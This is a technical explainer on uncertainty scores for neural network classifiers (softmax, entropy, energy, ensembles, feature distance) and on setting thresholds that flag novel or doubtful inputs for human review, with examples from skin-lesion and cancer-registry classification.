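# Using predictive uncertainty to flag novel inputs for human rechecking, and the accuracy trade-off in choosing a neural network

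## Why a classifier answers even when it has never seen anything like the input

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam" for an email. It can also report an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer deserves less trust. Users can have a person recheck every input whose score exceeds a chosen limit. Rechecking matters most for inputs unlike anything in the training examples, because the classifier still gives an answer for them, often a confident one.

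In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevus, the ordinary mole. The networks matched or beat dermatologists on photographs of those two conditions. The team then gave one of the networks 132 images of actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, and 1,518 of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth. The training data included neither condition, so both possible answers, melanoma and nevus, were wrong for all 1,650 images.

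The network was less confident on the keratoses than on moles, but about as confident as on melanomas, with no statistically significant difference for either condition. A doctor using only the confidence figure could not have told these harmless growths from cancer. Young and colleagues also trained versions that could decline to classify hard cases, but these rejected keratoses no more often than melanomas.

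### Softmax has no place for "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities for the known classes are all positive and add up to one, so there is no probability left for an unknown class. When the skin network gives melanoma 88%, that figure assumes the lesion is either a melanoma or a mole.

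Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities, 88% and 12%, as logits of −8 and −10. If low logits mean that an image resembles neither class, the probabilities don't include that information.

The exponential also exaggerates differences. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5, with the other still at 0, increases the first class's probability from 88% to more than 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, say this is why a classifier rarely gives all classes equal probability, even for inputs that belong to none of them. They fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, compared with 86% on the real digits it misread.

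Softmax is only part of the reason a classifier answers when an input is unfamiliar. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) notes that a trained network produces a score for any input of the right size, whether or not the input is acceptable. The skin network would score a holiday photograph cropped to fit, just as it would score an image of a mole. Developers can add an "other" class, but they have to fill it with examples, and the next unfamiliar input may not resemble any of those either.

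### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detection methods. Roughly, a collection of inputs is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Car pictures are OOD for an animal classifier because a car labelled "car" never occurs in animal data.

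*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two ways an input can differ from the training data. For example, a recognition system might be trained on daytime pictures without bicycles. At night, objects from the familiar classes look different but keep the same labels, which is a covariate shift. A bicycle introduces a novel class, which many papers call a semantic shift, and a bicycle at night combines both shifts.

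Under covariate shift the network may still be right, but it always misclassifies an input from a novel class because it maps every input to one of the classes it was trained on. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) build this into their definitions in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in different ways. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog, so flagging it would be a false alarm. This definition of OOD seems too narrow for a system with human reviewers. Networks often do badly on shifted images like this one, and a clinic might well want someone to look at them. The wider definition, which includes both shifted inputs and novel classes, suits that setting better.

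Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues treat pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD, and handwritten digits or surface textures as far OOD. The viceroy butterfly is an extreme example of nearness, because it looks almost exactly like the monarch apart from a black line across the viceroy's hindwing. Galil and colleagues tested 525 networks whose training classes included the monarch but not the viceroy, and every one labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

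The distinction between near and far is not sharp, though. Zhang and colleagues could not base it on meaning for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so they grouped the OOD collections by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" in that benchmark therefore means little more than "hard to detect", and detectors can be expected to do worse on it. The distinction can also apply to covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it to separate slight changes in the input statistics from large ones.

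### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers usually measure accuracy on images held out from the same collection as the training data. These images include no novel classes, so the accuracy does not measure how the network treats inputs from such classes. Two networks could both score 95% even if one gives low confidence to every unfamiliar lesion and the other gives high confidence.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration's 2019 challenge included an "unknown" category in its test set but not in its training set. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belong to this category. A network that can only choose among the eight trained diagnoses would get all of these images wrong. Even if it classified 90% of the other images correctly, its accuracy over the whole test set would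 be about 68%.

*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports results on the 6,191 images that remain after removing the unknown ones. This fairly measures how well a system separates eight diagnoses, but a clinic cannot exclude unknown cases in the same way.

Accuracy can also mislead when the classes stay the same and only the pictures change. Young and colleagues tested their network on melanomas and moles from a teledermatology service, where nobody had selected the best photographs. It classified 77.2% of them correctly, compared with the 90.7% expected from its validation results.

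### From input to human review

The network always returns a class, so a separate step has to decide whether to accept it. The system computes an uncertainty score for each prediction and compares it with a threshold chosen in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the input for a person to recheck; otherwise, it accepts the prediction without human review.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the same scheme as a pair (h, g), where h is the classifier and g gives each input a confidence score:

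$$(h,g)(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x,h) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is the threshold. The confidence g is uncertainty with the sign reversed, so the system abstains when g is low. Abstaining can take several forms in practice. Young and colleagues suggest that an ideal system would first check whether an image is fit for a decision, then either ask for a new photograph or defer to a human expert.

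Hasan and colleagues point out that a model with a rejection threshold could reach high accuracy by rejecting most of its inputs, so the aim is to reject as few as possible while keeping the accepted answers accurate. How well that works depends on the score and on what users want it to catch.

### One score, two jobs

Users generally want the score to flag both likely errors on familiar inputs, such as a melanoma that looks like a mole, and unfamiliar inputs, such as a keratosis. Hendrycks and Gimpel state these as separate problems: predicting whether the classifier has made a mistake, and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

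A perfect detector of errors would also flag every input from a novel class, because the classifier's answer to such an input is always wrong. For human review, that is probably the right ideal. But real scores are far from perfect, and they mostly measure how close the decision was between the known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a different matter from whether the input belongs to any of those classes. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the network can classify it with high confidence. They consider it fundamentally misconceived to detect novel inputs with such classifiers, a stronger conclusion than most of the field accepts.

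Under covariate shift, detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from catching errors, because the network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly, as when it labels a blurry photo of a dog as a dog.

Developers may test a confidence score only on its ability to catch errors among the trained classes, while users rely on it to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a network for emergency departments with three trained classes. On test images from these classes, at a confidence threshold of 0.80, the system kept 94% and deferred two of the four that it had misclassified. One of the other errors had a recorded probability of 1.00, so no threshold would have caught it. The network would also assign one of its three labels to look-alikes such as contact dermatitis, a drug eruption or a deep vein thrombosis, but the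 test set contained none. The results therefore cannot show whether a threshold would flag them, as the paper acknowledges.

### From Chow's reject option to softmax confidence

The idea of letting a machine reject an input is much older than modern neural networks, and for most of its history it applied only to familiar inputs. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters through noise. The best design had one channel for each character and another for rejection.

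*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for when a classifier should reject an input instead of answering, and showed how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based version of the problem to that paper. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Accepting the likeliest class has an expected cost of one minus its probability, so rejection has a lower expected cost whenever that probability is below 1 − d. If a human recheck costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should send a person every input for which its best answer is less than 90% likely to be right.

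Chow's rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Chow assumed that the underlying distributions were fully known, which is impossible for photographs of skin, and the calculation doesn't account for symbols from outside the alphabet.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave selective classification its current name and studied what can be guaranteed about a classifier trained on a finite set of examples. They describe a classifier that answers only where all the candidate rules that fit the training examples perfectly agree with each other. If the true rule is among the candidates, the classifier's answers are never wrong. With a finite number of candidates, the guaranteed limit on the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but with infinitely many it may have to reject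 every input.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also note that this optimal rule differs from the common practice of setting a threshold on the classifier's own soft output. That practice has continued anyway, presumably because it takes so little computation. Their theory assumes that one of the known labels is always correct, so it too leaves out novel classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) used the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to its top answer to detect both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They showed that this probability is misleading when taken at face value, but that it is still useful for ranking inputs because it tends to be lower for errors and OOD inputs than for correct answers.

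How useful a network's confidence is for flagging novel inputs depends on the data. In one experiment, a network learned to sort newsgroup posts into 15 subjects, with five others held back from training. When a correctly sorted post and a wrongly sorted one were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 89% of the time. A post on a trained subject had higher confidence than one on a held-back subject only 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On Reuters news stories, with six trained subjects and two held back, the corresponding figures were 89% and 92%. How well a confidence score catches errors is evidently a poor guide to how well it catches novel classes.

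Networks also differ in how well they separate novel classes from known ones. Across their 525 image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to do this better. Because this is only a tendency, anyone picking a network for human review must also decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for better flags.

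## How the uncertainty score is computed

A system can compute an uncertainty score from the network's final probabilities, from the logits used to calculate them, or from the values in the layer before the logits. It can also run the same input several times, or through several networks, and compare the answers. The choice depends partly on how much of the network the user can access. A clinic that buys a network as a sealed product may see only the probabilities, while the developer also has the logits and the training data and can train more networks.

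### Top probability and entropy

The simplest score is one minus the top softmax probability:

$$u_{\text{top}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The uncertainty score is the combined probability of all the known classes except the top one. If the skin network gives melanoma a probability of 88%, the score is 0.12. The score takes almost no extra computation because the system needs only the run that produces the answer.

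Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities and also needs one run:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With two classes the maximum is 0.693.

With two classes, entropy and the top-probability score always rank inputs in the same order, because both rise as the two probabilities get closer to equal. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose a network with five classes gives its top class 60%. The top-probability score is 0.4 however the remaining 40% is divided, but the entropy is 0.67 if it all goes to one other class and 1.23 if it is spread evenly over the other four. The difference may not matter much in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure equal to ln K minus the entropy, and its detection results were highly correlated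 with those of the top probability.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, gives the usual reason for applying entropy to novel inputs, which is that they can make the softmax probabilities more even. But they don't always do this, and when a classifier of cats and dogs is confident about an airplane, both uncertainty scores are low.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can adjust softmax probabilities after training by dividing every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature:

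$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe how to choose the temperature T in their paper on *probly*, a software package that collects uncertainty methods. Developers take labelled examples that the network did not train on and find the temperature that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This penalty grows quickly for confident errors, from 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of 50% to 4.6 when it has 1%. An overconfident network therefore tends to get a temperature above 1, which makes its probabilities more even. The aim is calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

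Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it doesn't change accuracy. Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, and softmax gives the highest probability to the highest logit. With logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, about 73% and 27% at T = 2, and about 98% and 2% at T = 0.5.

With two classes, changing the temperature changes every uncertainty score but not how the inputs rank. A clinic that rechecks the most uncertain tenth of its images would therefore recheck the same images as before, but one that rechecks every image below 80% confidence would recheck more images at a higher temperature.

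With three or more classes, changing the temperature can even change which of two images looks more uncertain. Suppose one image has logits 10, 9 and 0, and another has logits 10, 8 and 8. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 73% and 79%, so the first image looks more uncertain. At T = 4 they are 54% and 45%, so the second image looks more uncertain. This happens because the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits when the temperature is low, and raising the temperature gives the other classes more weight.

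Some detectors of novel inputs use high temperatures for this reason rather than for calibration. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) discusses one of them, ODIN. Follow-up studies traced its effectiveness to the temperature, which brings the softmax score closer to the logits. The score still recovers only part of the information in the logits, because softmax ignores their overall level at any temperature. A score that uses that level has to be computed without softmax.

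### Maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit with its sign reversed:

$$u_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

This also takes one run. Unlike softmax, it separates logits of 2 and 0, which score −2, from logits of −8 and −10, which score 8.

Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, which arises when a network has hundreds of classes and many look alike. An ordinary photograph of a familiar dog may then get a low top probability because several similar breeds share the total. If four breeds are equally plausible, none can get more than 25%. A softmax score would flag the photograph as unfamiliar even though only the exact breed is in doubt. The largest logit avoids this problem because it does not fall when other classes also have high logits.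 It also suits networks that give several labels to one picture, such as "dog" and "bicycle", because they have no softmax across the classes.

The energy score combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

where T is again a temperature, which they set to 1 for ordinary use. Higher energy means more uncertainty. The logits 2 and 0 have an energy of about −2.13, and the logits −8 and −10 an energy of about 7.87. Computing it takes one run and a sum.

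At T = 1, energy has an exact relation to the top softmax probability:

$$\ln \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

In the example, −2.13 + 2 is −0.13, which is the logarithm of 0.88. Liu and colleagues use this relation to explain why softmax confidence is poor at picking out novel inputs. Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and novel inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they report a softmax confidence of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a novel one, a photograph of a house number. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

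Energy and the maximum logit usually behave alike, since the sign-reversed energy at T = 1 is at least the top logit and at most ln K above it. Both are poor measures of how close a decision was. The maximum-logit score is −10 for logits of 10 and 10, which are a tie, and also for logits of 10 and 0, which clearly favor one class. The energy is −10.69 for the tie and −10.00 for the clear win, so the tie counts as slightly less uncertain. A lesion that strongly resembles both a melanoma and a mole could therefore pass unflagged, even though a doctor should see it. A clinic that wants to catch errors on familiar inputs as well as novel ones may need a softmax score alongside a logit score.

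Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs should have low energy because ordinary training raises the logit of the correct class for each training image and lowers the others. Energy is approximately the negative of the largest logit, so it should fall as that logit rises. However, training does not fix the overall level of the logits, which energy depends on. The training loss depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not its loss. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, but training does not guarantee it, so developers have to check.

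They can also train for it directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with an extra penalty on familiar images whose energy was above one limit, and on outlier images whose energy was below another:

$$\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

The outliers came from a large collection of pictures scraped from the web. Computing the score still takes one run of the network, but developers first have to find suitable outliers and retrain the network. Choosing outliers is as hard as choosing examples for an "other" class.

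Energy can also reflect differences between the known classes that are unrelated to novelty. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits on familiar data, even when the evidence for an input is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with text, can provide a similar score. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* describes Maximum Concept Matching, which uses the highest similarity between the image and the known concepts.

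### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

All the scores so far come from one run of one network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, object to treating the softmax output of such a run as the model's confidence. Many functions can fit the same training data and still differ widely on inputs far from it, and a single network represents only one of them. In their two-class example, one function assigns a distant point to a class with probability 1, but averaging over the plausible functions gives a less extreme probability.

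Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, produces a range of functions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step. Developers normally switch it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input M times with different random zeros, and averages the probabilities:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

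Here p with subscripts m and k is the probability of class k in run m. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and averages over their plausible values.

A network already trained with dropout needs no further training. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, a paper on a software library, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) list the method among those suited to cases where retraining takes too many resources. The extra computation comes when the network is in use. Hofman and colleagues ran each input 100 times, with half of the affected values set to zero on average. With enough hardware, the runs can happen at the same time and need not delay the answer, but they still take about 100 times as much computation as a single run.

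A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights and shuffle its training data differently. They average the networks' probabilities with the same formula and recommend using five networks by default.

Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different random sample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse. A sample the size of the training set, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks generally do better with more data. Random starting weights and shuffling the training data made the members different enough.

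An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, storage for all M networks, and M forward passes for each new input. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, training took roughly 3 hours for a single model and 25 hours for ensemble-based ones, which mostly had ten members. The networks started from pretrained weights, so the members differed only because of randomness in further training.

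Some ensembles save work by having their members share parts of the network. One version in *probly* shares most of the network and trains ten separate final layers. Another, called BatchEnsemble, shares each layer's table of weights and gives every member two short lists of numbers that rescale the table's rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Because the members share so much, their predictions presumably can't differ as much.

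Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022) reviewed 22 studies in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*. Sixteen used Monte Carlo dropout and nine used ensembles, with some using both. Four used test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the same image, such as rotated ones, and compares the predictions. Most studies then reduced the repeated predictions to an entropy or a variance.

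### Splitting entropy into two parts

Averaging the members' probabilities hides whether the members agreed. An average of 50% for melanoma might come from networks that all gave 50%, or from networks that gave opposite answers with great confidence. A standard decomposition separates the two cases:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k} \ln \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

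The left side is total predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, caused by ambiguity or noise in the data. The last term, mutual information, measures how far the members' probabilities lie from their average. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and which more data could reduce. The same formula works for repeated dropout runs.

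Suppose an ensemble of three networks classifies lesions as melanoma or mole. The table gives the results for three images, in natural logarithms.

| Members' probabilities (melanoma/mole) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5, 0.5/0.5, 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99/0.01, 0.01/0.99, 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.268 | 0.425 |
| 0.99/0.01, 0.99/0.01, 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

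For the image in the top row, all three networks assign a probability of 0.5 to each class. Their average is also 0.5 for each class, so the total entropy is 0.693, and none of it comes from disagreement between the networks.

In the middle row, the average is again 0.5/0.5 and the total entropy is again 0.693. But the two confident members each have an entropy of only 0.056, which lowers the average member entropy to 0.268. The remaining 0.425 is mutual information, which distinguishes this image from the one above it even though their total entropy is the same.

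Suppose that the image in the bottom row shows a keratosis. All three networks give melanoma a probability of 99%, so the total entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information is 0. The answer therefore passes any threshold that ordinary confident answers pass, and nobody rechecks it. Adding members would not help if they all gave the same answer. An ensemble can reveal a novel input only if its members disagree or are individually unsure.

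The names of the two parts can also mislead. If three networks all gave a keratosis 0.5/0.5, the formula would count the whole 0.693 as aleatoric, even though the networks are uncertain because none of them has ever seen a keratosis. Mutual information would be zero, so only total entropy would flag the image. Hofman and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that the entropy-based split lacks several properties that a principled separation should have.

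In their comparison, Hofman and colleagues generally use total uncertainty to reject likely errors and epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. This makes sense for research that tests the two tasks separately. A clinic wants a person to see the images in both the top and middle rows, so mutual information alone would be a poor basis for its flags.

Another measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. It is 0.32 for the middle row and 0 for the other two. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this measure with mutual information, computed in base-2 logarithms. With these logarithms, the maximum total entropy for two classes is 1 and the mutual information in the middle row is about 0.61.

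### Evidential and credal methods

An evidential network is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one run. It gives each class a positive number α that works like a count of evidence, and together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. In the version Hofman and colleagues describe, α is 1 plus the exponential of the class's output. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values, and the epistemic score, called vacuity, is the number of classes divided by that sum. With two classes, α values of 1 and 1 give probabilities of 0.5/0.5 and a vacuity of 1, which means there is no evidence. Values of 100 and 100 also give 0.5/0.5, but the vacuity is 0.01, which means there is plenty of evidence, split evenly between the classes. Developers have to train the network with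 a special loss, and it isn't guaranteed to learn to give little evidence to inputs it has never seen. A variant called Posterior Network addresses this by estimating how densely each class's training examples surround the input in the network's internal space, so an input far from all of them should get almost no evidence. Hofman and colleagues cite critics who doubt that evidential methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, and their own benchmark supports those doubts.

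Credal methods use a set of plausible lists of class probabilities instead of a single list. Wang and colleagues build the set from an ensemble or from repeated runs by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. The epistemic score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. In the middle row of the table, the probability of melanoma ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, so the highest entropy is 0.693, the lowest is 0.056 and the score is 0.637. The score depends on the extremes, not on how many members gave them. If the member that gave melanoma 0.01 gave it 0.99 instead, the range would be 0.5 to 0.99 and the score would still be 0.637, while mutual information would fall from 0.425 to 0.193. For two classes, Wang and colleagues also use the width of the range, which would fall from 0.98 to 0.49. A credal score needs as many runs as the ensemble behind it and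 no extra training, but with more than two classes the computer has to search for the highest and lowest entropy.

### Mahalanobis distance in feature space

Before a network computes its logits, it turns the input into a long list of numbers called features. A distance score compares these features with those of the training data. Li and colleagues give the usual version, which uses the Mahalanobis distance:

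$$d(x) = \min_c \, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here e(x) is the list of features for the input, μ_c is the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the distance from e(x) to the nearest class average.

The covariance matrix makes the distance account for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 3 units from the class average adds 9 to the score on the first feature but only 0.09 on the second.

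Scoring a new input takes one run through the network. Before that, developers have to run the training data through the network once to estimate the averages and the covariance, so a user without that data cannot set up the score. The score's advantage is that it does not depend on how confidently the network chooses a class. A keratosis that the network labels melanoma with 99% probability could still have features far from those of any melanoma in the training set.

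However, the score can only use features the network has learned, and a network trained to separate melanomas from moles may not have learned any that distinguish a keratosis from both. Li and colleagues add that the distance also includes features irrelevant to what makes an input novel, and that developers cannot identify these features without examples of the novel inputs.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, one of the methods in *probly*, combines a feature score with a softmax score. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats low density at the input's features as epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. One run of the network produces both scores, but developers have to constrain the network during training so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs.

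The resulting scores are on different scales. Entropy for two classes cannot exceed 0.693, a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, and an energy can be negative. To interpret a score of 5, one has to know what scores the network gives to ordinary inputs.

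## How a score becomes a request for human review

Developers learn which scores are ordinary by running the trained network on validation data, which are labelled inputs it did not train on. They sort these inputs from least to most uncertain and decide how far down the list to accept the network's answers. The score at that point becomes the threshold for human review. Raising the threshold sends fewer inputs to people but lets more wrong answers through.

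### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the network's answer without review. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs only. For n labelled inputs, let aᵢ be 1 if the system accepts input i and 0 if it flags it, and let eᵢ be 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}$$

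Suppose the skin network classifies 100 lesions and gets 10 wrong. If the system flags 20 lesions, including 7 of the misclassified ones, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show this curve for ResNet18, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a companion to their paper on novel classes. They use the top softmax probability as the confidence score. At full coverage, the selective risk is about 5%. At 80% coverage, it is about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of the accepted answers are correct.

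The network therefore misclassifies about 500 of every 10,000 images. The 8,000 accepted images contain about 40 of these errors, and the 2,000 flagged images contain the other 460. Flagging catches more than 90% of the errors, but the network had classified about 77% of the flagged images correctly. Flagging 2,000 images at random would have caught only about 100 errors and left the selective risk at 5%.

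A perfect score would do much better than ResNet18's. Rabanser and Papernot describe the upper limit for a network with overall accuracy a, which is reached when the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The accepted answers are then 100% accurate at any coverage up to a. At higher coverage, their accuracy is a divided by the coverage. With 95% accuracy, flagging the right 5% of images would catch every error. ResNet18 flags four times as many images and still misses 40 errors. No score can be expected to close this gap completely, because some images are ambiguous and nobody could tell in advance which of them the network will get wrong.

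The curve describes familiar images only, because CIFAR-10's test set has no novel classes.

### Starting from a review budget

Staff at US cancer registries read pathology reports and record details such as where each tumor started. In *CAT*, Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018) wanted a network to take over the easier reports. The national program that collects this data covered about 30% of US cancer cases at the time. The researchers estimated that the same staff could cover the whole country only if the network sent them at most 30% of the reports.

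To meet a budget like this, developers compute the uncertainty score for each validation input and set the threshold at the value that 30% of the scores exceed. They don't need to know which of the network's answers are right, so a registry or hospital could set the threshold using its own recent inputs before anyone has labelled them.

A budget, however, doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. Hengartner and colleagues tested a network that assigned each report one of 139 primary cancer sites and got 24.64% of the reports wrong. When it classified only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy was 95%, which they considered comparable to manual coding. When it classified only about 20%, its accuracy was 99%. The budget required it to classify 70%, which would have put its accuracy below 95% and short of what the registries wanted.

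### Starting from a target error rate

Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, started from a target accuracy instead. They set it at 97%, roughly the accuracy they give for the registrars themselves. They worked on the same kind of reports with far more data, including about 1.9 million reports for training and 398,266 for validation. Their networks had to identify the cancer's primary site, its more exact subsite, the side of the body and the type of tissue. None of the networks reached 97% on any of these four tasks when they had to classify every report.

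For each task, they lowered the coverage on the validation reports until the accepted answers were about 97% accurate, then fixed the threshold. They tried several confidence scores, and the difference between the top two probabilities generally needed fewer rejections than the top probability alone. They then applied the thresholds to 371,820 newer reports from the same five registries. Accuracy on the accepted reports exceeded 97% on every task.

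The network had to leave most reports to people on the harder tasks. It kept only 40.3% of the reports for subsite and 31.1% for tissue type, each of which had hundreds of possible classes. Peluso and colleagues argue that this still saves a great deal of work, because the coding system runs in 13 registries and processes more than three million reports a year. A network can keep more reports when the task is easier. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025) describes one that looked for cancer that had spread. Keeping 72.9% of the reports raised its recall, the share of such cases it found, from 0.894 to 0.969.

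When there are few validation inputs, a threshold that just meets the target on them may have done so by luck. A stricter method, which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces to work by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, computes an upper limit on the true selective risk at each candidate threshold. It then picks the highest-coverage threshold whose upper limit is within the target.

The limit can be much higher than the observed error rate. Suppose the system accepts 100 validation inputs at a threshold fixed in advance, and all 100 answers are right. The true error rate could still be almost 3%, because a network with that error rate would get 100 in a row right about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, developers would need 299 accepted answers with no errors. Trying many thresholds requires even more data, since each one is another chance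 to pass by luck.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers with 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images. A threshold qualifies only if it accepts at least 20 of these images and its upper limit meets the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns "not certified" and accepts nothing. The guarantee holds with 95% probability, but only if future inputs come from the same population as the labelled images. Inputs with more novel classes than before would break that condition.

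### Starting from costs

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* proves that a fixed budget, a target error rate and a fixed cost of rejection all lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the threshold. The system should flag an input when the probability that the network's answer is wrong, or more generally the expected cost of accepting that answer, is above the threshold. The score can also be an energy or a distance, as long as it ranks the inputs in the same order.

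Chow's version of the cost rule uses a single cost for rejecting an input. When a person reviews the rejected inputs, that cost has two parts, because the review takes time and the person can also be wrong. The system should request a review when

$$P(\text{network wrong}) \times C_{\text{error}} \;>\; P(\text{person wrong}) \times C_{\text{error}} + C_{\text{review}}$$

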